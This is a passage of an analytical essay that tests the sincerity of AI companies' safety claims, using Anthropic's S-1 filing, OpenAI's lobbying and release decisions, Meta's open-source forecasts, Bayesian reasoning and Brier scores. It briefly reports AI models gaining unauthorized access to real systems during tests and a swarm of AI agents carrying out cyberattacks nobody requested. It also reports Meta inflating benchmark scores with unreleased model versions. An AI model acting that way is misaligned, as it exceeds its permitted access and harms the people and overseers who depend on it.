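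ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup (2020) answered for the company in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He objected that the sample held less than 3% of the available advertorials and that it failed to distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. He also cited a critical review of the method. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for that review to defend itself against lawsuits.

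In *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) searched 1,448 advertorials and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on climate change. Of those, 72% expressed doubt. The complaint about sample size fails because most of the advertorials dealt with other subjects.

The complaint about combining the two companies is stronger. Before the merger, the internal documents were mostly Exxon's and the advertorials Mobil's, so the percentages partly compare one company's private words with another's public ones. Supran and Oreskes reply that Mobil staff described the danger of warming and foresaw restrictions on fossil fuels in a 1983 report, and that the merged company's advertorials still cast doubt. This evidence is enough to support their conclusion, but the percentages still mix two companies.

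### Anthropic's warning to investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, is in the SEC's public database, and its risk factors start on page 26.

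Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, as it had already told the public. Its S-1 filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern exists even "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan also notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade. His post appears in Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

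Anthropic's marketing is gentler. On its website, the company promises products that "put safety at the frontier" and talks about mitigating AI's risks, without mentioning extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, stressed its "safety-first" culture at the stock market listing in November. Anthropic (2026) also doesn't mention danger in the notice announcing the filing, but that omission means little because SEC rules limit such notices to bare facts about the offering.

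Anthropic therefore passes on this proposition. It affirmed the danger to investors and to the public and denied it to nobody.

The warnings still differ in degree. The one to investors gives no probability, and someone who reads that the worry exists "within our organization" may picture a few anxious researchers, not the chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The State of AI had predicted in September that the lawyers would translate catastrophe into ordinary business risks such as regulation, reputation and liability, and they partly did. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns that lagging safety measures could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm",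 but the filing also includes the blunt warning about humanity.

That warning is much weaker evidence than a confession, even though it might put buyers off, because risk warnings protect the company that issues them. SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of owning its shares. If one of them later comes true and the price collapses, the company can defend itself in a lawsuit by citing the warning. Courts may also find that a hopeful forecast was not misleading if specific cautions came with it. Once Amodei had published a number, leaving the subject out would have given investors' lawyers strong evidence against the company.

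Suppose 95% of companies that believed in the danger would include the warning, and so would 90% of companies that privately thought it was nonsense but had a chief executive on record about it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the warning is very weak evidence that a company believes in the danger. A prospectus is also a poor place to look for signs that investors were told something different, because reporters and regulators read it the same day, making it a public statement in Farrell and Gibbons's terms. Anthropic's statements to large investors in private meetings before the listing would be a better test.

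The length of the warnings is not much better as evidence. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports almost 70,000 words, compared with Meta's 15,600. But much of that text is about matters such as the hundreds of billions of dollars Anthropic has committed to computing.

Investors got a more worrying account than the public did of whether Anthropic's safety work will keep up with its models. "Safety-first" suggests to the public that it will. Investors read in the filing that the company's success depends largely on building the best models, and that these may advance faster than "our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors,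 even though Amodei publicly supports an industry-wide slowdown. A company can put safety first and still fail at it, so this counts as a difference of emphasis, though a large one.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

Lobbying is often a better place to look, because companies do much of it out of public view. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that government regulation of powerful models would be critical, and suggested licensing them. The following month, Billy Perrigo's *Time* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* described documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They showed that in September 2022 OpenAI had sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In the paper, OpenAI objected to a proposal that could have put general-purpose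 systems in the "high risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban, and argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself. Some of the changes OpenAI wanted later appeared in the European Parliament's text. OpenAI told *Time* it had written at the request of policymakers.

OpenAI's paper and Altman's testimony don't contradict each other, though OpenAI looks hypocritical if they are judged against a proposition as loose as "governments should regulate AI". Altman wanted licenses for models above some level of capability, and someone could honestly want that and also think GPT-3 fell below it. OpenAI also wrote the paper eight months before the hearing, and before it released ChatGPT. Still, OpenAI publicly supported regulation in general while privately opposing a particular rule that would have cost it money. That is modest evidence that the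 public support was partly for show. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also opposed a rule of the kind Altman recommended.

Critics accuse Anthropic of the same thing. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the charge that the company lobbied against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. Anthropic was open about at least its opposition to enforcement before harm, because it made its objections to a California bill public in 2024. Open opposition to a rule may be self-interested, but it doesn't show that a company told different audiences different things.

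### What inconsistency can cost

A statement is stronger evidence when the speaker would face consequences if it were false. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

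In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be an untrue statement if the company does not hold it. The opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about how the company formed it. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Alphabet ruling gives Anthropic a legal reason to tell investors, as Mills reports it did, that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests.

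All this pushes companies to disclose dangers to investors, but it does much less to restrain vague reassurance, because courts usually treat phrases such as "safety-first" as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. Proving that investors were misled can also be difficult. Columbia Journalism Review's *Exxon's snake oil* reports that New York sued ExxonMobil for defrauding investors about climate risk, sought up to $1.6 billion, and lost. The case concerned what ExxonMobil had told investors about its accounting for climate costs, so the verdict did not settle whether its advertorials were misleading.

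Promises to customers come under a different law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act, again without proving intent, against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

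The FTC's investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone, but the agency can compel both to produce private records of what they knew when they advertised their safety. Outsiders would otherwise see those records only if they leaked. Since the inquiry became public, both companies have had a stronger reason to keep their marketing consistent with the records. Consistent statements made after October 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than earlier ones.

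## Whether the company ever changed course against its own interest

A company gives up little by making a statement, even when it makes the same one to every audience. An outsider can often learn more by checking whether any of the company's changes of mind lost it money, time or political favor. New evidence about AI will sometimes help a company and sometimes hurt it, so a company that follows the evidence should occasionally reach a conclusion it would rather have avoided. If every conclusion Larch reached in ten years raised its revenue, either Larch was lucky or something besides the evidence influenced them.

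### Why honest beliefs do not drift

A rational person can't expect the next piece of evidence to make them, on average, more confident of a claim. If they did expect that, they would already have a reason to be more confident now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

expected posterior = prior

The expected posterior is the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Larch gives a 50% chance to the claim that military work makes the world safer, and commissions a study. The study has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so Larch should expect support 60% of the time. Support would raise Larch's belief to 2/3, and a lack of support would lower it to 1/4. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is where Larch started.

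People often break this rule. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that political beliefs change predictably as people sort themselves into like-minded groups, and that standard rational models don't allow this predictability. An engineer who joins Larch with doubts about military work and fully expects to lose them within two years is in a similar position.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives statistical tests from a related result. The tests measure how far a belief moves by adding up the squares of its changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest when the probability p is 50%. For a rational person, the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Suppose an executive's belief in a convenient claim goes from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The movement is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, but uncertainty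 falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. She has become confident with few of the setbacks that real evidence usually brings. One such series proves little, because the two quantities need to match only on average, but many similar series would be suspicious. The test doesn't require knowing how strong the evidence was.

However, failing the test doesn't show that a person had a motive. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their own wages and found that the movement in their beliefs was 518% of the fall in their uncertainty. In a rational group, it would be 100%. People also responded more strongly to offers that were higher than they expected. An executive whose beliefs fail the test may likewise just be bad at handling evidence.

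### Counting reversals

AI companies don't publish their probabilities month by month, so an outsider has to count changes of position instead. Suppose a company has changed its position ten times, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt its business. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, 10 have exactly nine changes that help and one has ten, so the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

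That figure is far too harsh on real companies, partly because the martingale property requires the expected change in belief to be zero, but not that increases and decreases be equally likely. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 10% chance that its safeguards have a serious flaw, and such a flaw would have a 20% chance of causing an accident each year. A quiet year lowers Larch's belief in the flaw to about 8%, while an accident would raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes still average 10%. But the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 91%, so an honest company would most likely grow a little more relaxed every year for a decade.

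Reversals aren't independent either. If ten policy changes all followed from two decisions about strategy, and each decision had an even chance of helping the business, both decisions, and so all ten changes, would help it a quarter of the time. Young companies also tend to begin with strict promises, which are easier to loosen than tighten. If honest changes of view helped the business 80% of the time, there would be a 38% chance that at least nine out of ten did.

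The most important limit is that the property applies to beliefs, not policies. A policy also depends on prices, rivals and laws, so a company can rationally predict that its policy will change. Larch might think for ten years that there is a 40% chance military work makes the world safer, then sign a contract in the eleventh because the ministry doubled its offer. A run of profitable policy changes is therefore consistent with both strategic change and motivated reasoning. But if a company says it made all ten changes because of what it learned, it is making a claim about its beliefs, and an outsider can apply the property to that claim.

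The count also depends on who compiles the list. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's professed caution. They included $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden much state AI law. Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) also counts as nine items in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters on biology questions and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these required substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Neither Calvin nor Amodei sampled Anthropic's decisions by a fixed rule, so the equal totals have no statistical meaning, and it is more useful to look closely at a few decisions that required large sacrifices.

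### What makes a sacrifice informative

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains when observers can learn something from a sacrifice. Employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can see who has a degree. They can use the degree to identify able applicants only if earning one takes less able people so much more effort that they decide it isn't worth it. If a degree is worth the effort for everyone, everyone will get one, and employers will learn nothing from it, however hard it is to earn.

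Suppose Larch could refuse a contract worth $200 million in profit and gain a reputation worth $150 million. If Larch cares only about money, it will sign, because refusing would lose it $50 million. If it would also pay $100 million to keep its models out of weapons, it will refuse, because the refusal is worth $50 million more to it than the contract. A refusal would then show that Larch cares about keeping its models out of weapons. But if the reputation were worth $250 million, Larch would refuse either way, so a refusal wouldn't show whether it cares.

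Statements can be informative for a similar reason when they go against the speaker's known leanings. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) to argue that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can warn a leader of dangers that a neutral advisor's could not. For example, a sales chief might recommend releasing 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. Her advice to release has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favor of safety, because she nearly always gives it. Her advice to hold a model back has a ratio of 40/5 = 8 in favor of danger, twice the ratio of 4 that a neutral advisor who is right 80% of the time provides either way. To interpret the sales chief's advice like this, the leader has to know which way she leans.

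An outsider can use four questions to judge what an act cost a company:

- What did the company give up, and could it have kept it? A loss that was coming anyway is not a sacrifice.
- For how long did it give this up?
- Can it get back what it lost?
- Who else gained? The act cost more if rivals picked up the business, and less if it also burdened them or impressed customers.

The answers should reflect what the company could expect when it acted, because a gamble that later pays off was still a gamble.

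### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would end the partnership and label the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on a Friday (ARY News, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government had never applied that label to an American company before, and that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. The Pentagon then applied the label, and courts have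 since disagreed about whether it could.

The contract was worth $200 million, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language profile *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), so losing the full amount in one year would have cut revenue by about 2%. The label was a more serious threat because it could drive away customers who also sell to the military. Anthropic's prospectus warns that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The total loss is hard to estimate because it would include potential customers who never contacted the company, and they can't be counted.

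The loss had no end date, and Anthropic had to keep choosing it, because the company could have tried to recover the business at any time by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Rivals stood to gain, since OpenAI and xAI had reportedly already accepted the terms, according to *Anthropic refuses Pentagon’s new terms, standing firm on lethal autonomous weapons*.

Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $60 billion by September, but this is weak evidence that the refusal was good business, because the company could not have counted on that growth in February and much of it came from its coding product. Some of its investors, who had money at stake, saw the refusal as a mistake rather than useful publicity. According to iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, they complained that Amodei ignored experienced technology leaders even on threats as serious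 as the Pentagon dispute.

Anthropic passes the test here because its refusal went against its own interest. The refusal is good evidence that the two limits were not a pretext, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic changes its mind, because the company was keeping an old position rather than adopting a new one. The limits were also narrow. Amodei supported most military uses and wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to defense.

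In the same statement, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his figure, this cost more than the contract, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted against its own interest, because the ban also pleased Washington and kept Claude away from potential Chinese competitors.

### The June calls for a slowdown

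Anthropic and OpenAI gave up much less when they called for a slowdown in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within two weeks both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's post came days after its filing, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

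Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. Quartz (2026) reported its argument that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown needed several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had. That may well be right, but an offer to stop if everyone else does requires no sacrifice until the others accept, and a company with no wish to stop could make it just as easily. The June calls are therefore almost no evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

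Later in the year, besides pausing training in August, OpenAI took the more expensive step of announcing that it would not go public in 2026. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman called a listing unwise while safety and alignment work was unfinished. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, and Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay it. Defenders of the listing argued that going public suits a company that promises safety, because public companies face stricter disclosure and outside scrutiny.

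OpenAI deserves some credit for postponing its listing, but it can still list later, and it had a business reason to wait. Anthropic had overtaken it in annualized revenue, according to Huxiu's *不要恨达里奥，那会影响你的判断力* (2026), so investors would have compared it with a faster-growing rival. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitting that no lab, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

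### Amodei's proposals of September and November

In September, Amodei (2026) changed his position on slowing AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that he now thought it necessary. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

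Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown doesn't qualify as a sacrifice by Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A rule that slows everyone equally protects the leader, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The steps Anthropic took alone are better candidates for a change against its own interest. It committed to one in September, and Amodei (2026) described the others in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

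| What Anthropic did alone | What it gave up | Duration and recovery | Who else gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave outside evaluators access like an employee's | Secrecy and some control over bad news | Ongoing; it can end the access but can't take back what they learned | The public, and rivals who read the findings |
| Delayed the pretraining of its next model | Part of its lead | At least six weeks, which it can't get back | Rivals |
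| Agreed to wait before using a new model for research on making future models more capable | Some research speed | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier; an experiment it can end | Rivals, slightly |

The delay is the most convincing of these. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a delay that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. However, outsiders can't check the original schedule, and one of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which are among the company's most valuable property. Amodei also revealed the delay less than two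 weeks after the company's stock market debut, when the news could no longer lower the price at which Anthropic sold its shares.

The waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is nearly speechless at how inadequate it is. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits, at 14 days each, would total 84 days. Anthropic can sell the model during each wait. Amodei's proposed law would make every leading company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has volunteered for less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

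### Conviction, marketing or regulatory capture

Critics give two reasons a company might profit from its own warnings. One is "doom marketing", which means advertising a product's power by calling it dangerous. The other is regulatory capture. Huxiu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead on AI, accuses Anthropic of this, meaning that it spreads fear to win rules that keep new companies out. If either explanation is right, Anthropic leans toward issuing warnings, and by Calvert's reasoning another warning from it tells listeners little.

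According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This is a useful challenge, and the six-week delay partly meets it. But a company that refuses to stop alone may still be sincere, because it may believe that a less careful rival would take the lead.

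The content of the rules a company asks for is more revealing. A company trying to keep out competitors would want requirements that are expensive for small firms, a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits. One that feared its own technology would instead want the heaviest duties to fall on the most advanced developers, including itself, and would leave other safeguards in place.

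Anthropic's record is mixed. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees with both positions.

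The November position is hard to explain as regulatory capture, and the proposals don't seem to have won much political favor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But the draft is more worrying evidence, because Anthropic gave it to legislators privately. Amodei published the essay after the leak had embarrassed the company, so he may have learned from the criticism or merely retreated from it.

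The marketing explanation predicts that a company will boast about dangerous abilities and hide failures that make it look careless. Anthropic publicly reported in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which counts against this explanation. But it still played down a danger when its own reputation was at risk. It told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Mowshowitz notes that it later walked back this claim.

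The next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulate should provide better evidence. If it again overrides state law, Sacks's explanation, regulatory capture, will become more likely. That explanation will be much harder to believe if Anthropic instead backs a bill that preserves state laws and lawsuits, and keeps backing it when the costs fall mainly on Anthropic.

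## Whether the predictions implied by the stated reasons came true

A company's reason for a reversal usually depends on claims about the future, which an outsider can check later. When Larch says that democracies will be less safe if the best AI companies stay out of defense, it implies that hostile states will soon field AI weapons, that its own ministry would otherwise buy from worse suppliers, and that Larch's involvement will make the weapons safer. Leaders who made a major decision based on these predictions would want to know whether they were right, but would have no need to find out if the stated reasons were only a cover. An outsider can therefore look at whether the predictions came true and whether the company checked.

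### From a reason to a score

The procedure has six steps.

1. Quote the reason, with its date, from the original announcement. Later retellings tend to leave out the parts that failed.
2. Derive predictions that have a deadline and that two strangers would judge the same way. "A hostile state will use AI to select targets in combat by the end of 2029" works, and "the world will become more dangerous" does not.
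3. Turn the company's wording into probabilities, using a scale fixed beforehand. One workable scale gives 95% to "will" and other flat statements, 80% to "expect" and "committed", and 60% to "hope". "Could" gets no number, because nothing that happens can contradict it.
4. Choose a baseline, which is the score that someone with no special knowledge would have earned.
5. Score the predictions, hits as well as misses.
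6. Record whether the company went back to its claims, and what it concluded.

For the fifth step, forecasters often use a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each prediction and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose Larch makes five predictions at 80% and two come true. Each hit adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each miss adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.40. Larch did worse than someone who knew nothing and always said 50%, who would score 0.25 whatever happened.

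The formula also penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes something is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 80%, and a worse score of 0.18 by saying 95%. For easy predictions, though, 0.25 is too lenient a baseline. If nine in ten predictions of a certain kind come true, anyone can score 0.09 by saying 90% every time.

Five predictions are a small sample. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get two or fewer right in about 6% of such samples, while one who does no better than a coin toss would do so in half of them. A score that low is therefore nearly nine times as likely from the second forecaster, which is good evidence that Larch was overconfident but not that it was insincere. The direction of the misses is better evidence about motive. If all three made the defense contract look better than it was, wishful thinking or a pretext becomes more likely.

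### OpenAI's billions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and gave the cost of computing as its reason. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to "invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It added that no existing legal structure suited this purpose. OpenAI made this forecast when the new company had about 100 employees and no commercial product.

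Outsiders can now check other claims in the announcement, including one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

| Claim in March 2019 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will need to invest billions | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Capped returns will let it raise the capital | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| It hopes to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI | 60% | False: it launched its first commercial product in June 2020 | 0.36 |
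| It expects later investors to get a lower cap than the first round's 100 times their money | 80% | False in the end: it abolished the caps in 2025 | 0.64 |

The average is 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50%. A more lenient scorer might count the last claim as true because the caps survived for six years, which would lower the average to 0.10. With so few predictions, one debatable judgment can change the result from poor to good.

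Knowing which predictions came true is more useful than knowing the overall success rate. OpenAI was wrong about how restrained it would be in making money, and both departures from its predictions were profitable. Its central forecast, that it would need money, held up very well. Microsoft invested $1 billion within five months, as OpenAI (2019) announced that July. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even that sum petty cash compared with what the lab would need. Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion more in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

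OpenAI predicted that it would need billions of dollars, and it partly made that forecast come true by raising and spending the money. Its spending doesn't show that it needed to spend that much. A fairer check is whether competitors kept up while spending less, and mostly they didn't. Google, Anthropic and Meta all spent billions too. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a strong model could cost less than people had assumed, but the leading companies went on to spend more. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for an accurate forecast.

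Nobody can test the claim that a nonprofit could not have raised the money, because OpenAI stopped trying to raise it as one. The accurate forecast also doesn't show what motivated the founders, since people who wanted to get rich would have been as likely to expect to need large sums as people who wanted to build safe AI. The founders' private emails are better evidence of their motives.

### OpenAI's reasons against open release

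A month before creating the new company, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people could misuse such models: writing misleading news, impersonating others, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI said only that these things "could" happen, so the predictions get no score. It may not have been evasive, since a precaution can make sense against a danger that is only 10% likely. If the danger did not appear, a 10% forecast would have a squared error of just 0.01. Withholding the model also made misuse less likely, so a year without misuse might have meant that the precaution worked. But OpenAI could have given a rough probability. At the time, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital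 rights group, accepted that the risks deserved debate but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI made two claims that can be scored at 95%, and both came true. It wrote that other researchers could reproduce the model and that it would discuss its decision publicly again in six months. It published that follow-up in August 2019. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had by then found no malicious use of the versions already released and knew of five groups that had replicated the full model.

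That November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It had set a date, measured something relevant and let the result affect its decision, as we would expect if it believed its stated reason.

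OpenAI's record on GPT-4 is worse. When it launched the model in March 2023, it kept the weights and technical details secret. Fortune (2023) quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, saying the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research. He fully expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious" to everyone that releasing AI openly was unwise.

Sutskever's sentence counts as an 80% forecast on the scale above, and "a few years" can reasonably mean three. The forecast had failed by March 2026, for a squared error of 0.64. OpenAI had helped to refute it in August 2025 by releasing two open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one came close to the company's own o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The average squared error for this forecast and the two correct ones from 2019 is 0.215, almost all of it from Sutskever's.

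Sutskever may have meant only extremely powerful AI. A month later he said that current capabilities were not that high, and that it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future (recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). The 2025 release is consistent with that view. Before the release, OpenAI tested the worst that an attacker might do by retraining the model, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger model below the "High" risk thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating and handling severe risks. Goldman (2025) points out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology closed. If Sutskever did mean only extremely powerful AI, his forecast has no deadline and has not yet failed.

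But if the models of 2023 were not very dangerous, competition, not safety, explains why OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* reports that Sutskever at first gave staying ahead of rivals as the main reason. The blog downes.ca also took his remark that open-sourcing did not make sense to be about business rather than safety.

The two reasons also imply different behavior later. A company worried only about safety would release its older models once it judged them harmless, while one worried about competition would wait until rivals' free models began to attract developers. OpenAI released no open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2, then released two within seven months of DeepSeek's R1. This timing fits the competition explanation better, and because Sutskever had been open about that motive, the shift looks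 more like a change of strategy than a pretext. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" but did not say which prediction was wrong. Sutskever, who had made the prediction, left the company in 2024.

### Meta's case for openness

Meta took the opposite side. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, along with new versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes his argument that openness would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies and spread the technology more evenly and safely. He also gave business reasons, including that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

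| Claim in July 2024 | Probability | Outcome by October 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg expects AI development to stay so competitive that releasing a model gives little away | 80% | True that it stayed competitive | 0.04 |
| He expects Llama models to become the industry's most advanced, starting in 2025 | 80% | False | 0.64 |
| Selling access to models isn't Meta's business | 95% | False since July 2026 | 0.90 |
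| Meta is committed to open-source AI | 80% | False in April 2026, when it kept its new leading model closed | 0.64 |

The average is 0.56, much worse than a coin toss. The claim about selling access was true when Zuckerberg made it, but excluding it improves the average only to 0.44.

The forecast about Llama failed first. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that critics widely panned Llama 4 when it appeared in April 2025, and that Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions to raise its test scores. In July 2025, Zuckerberg gave a new reason for caution in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that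 Meta might retreat from openness.

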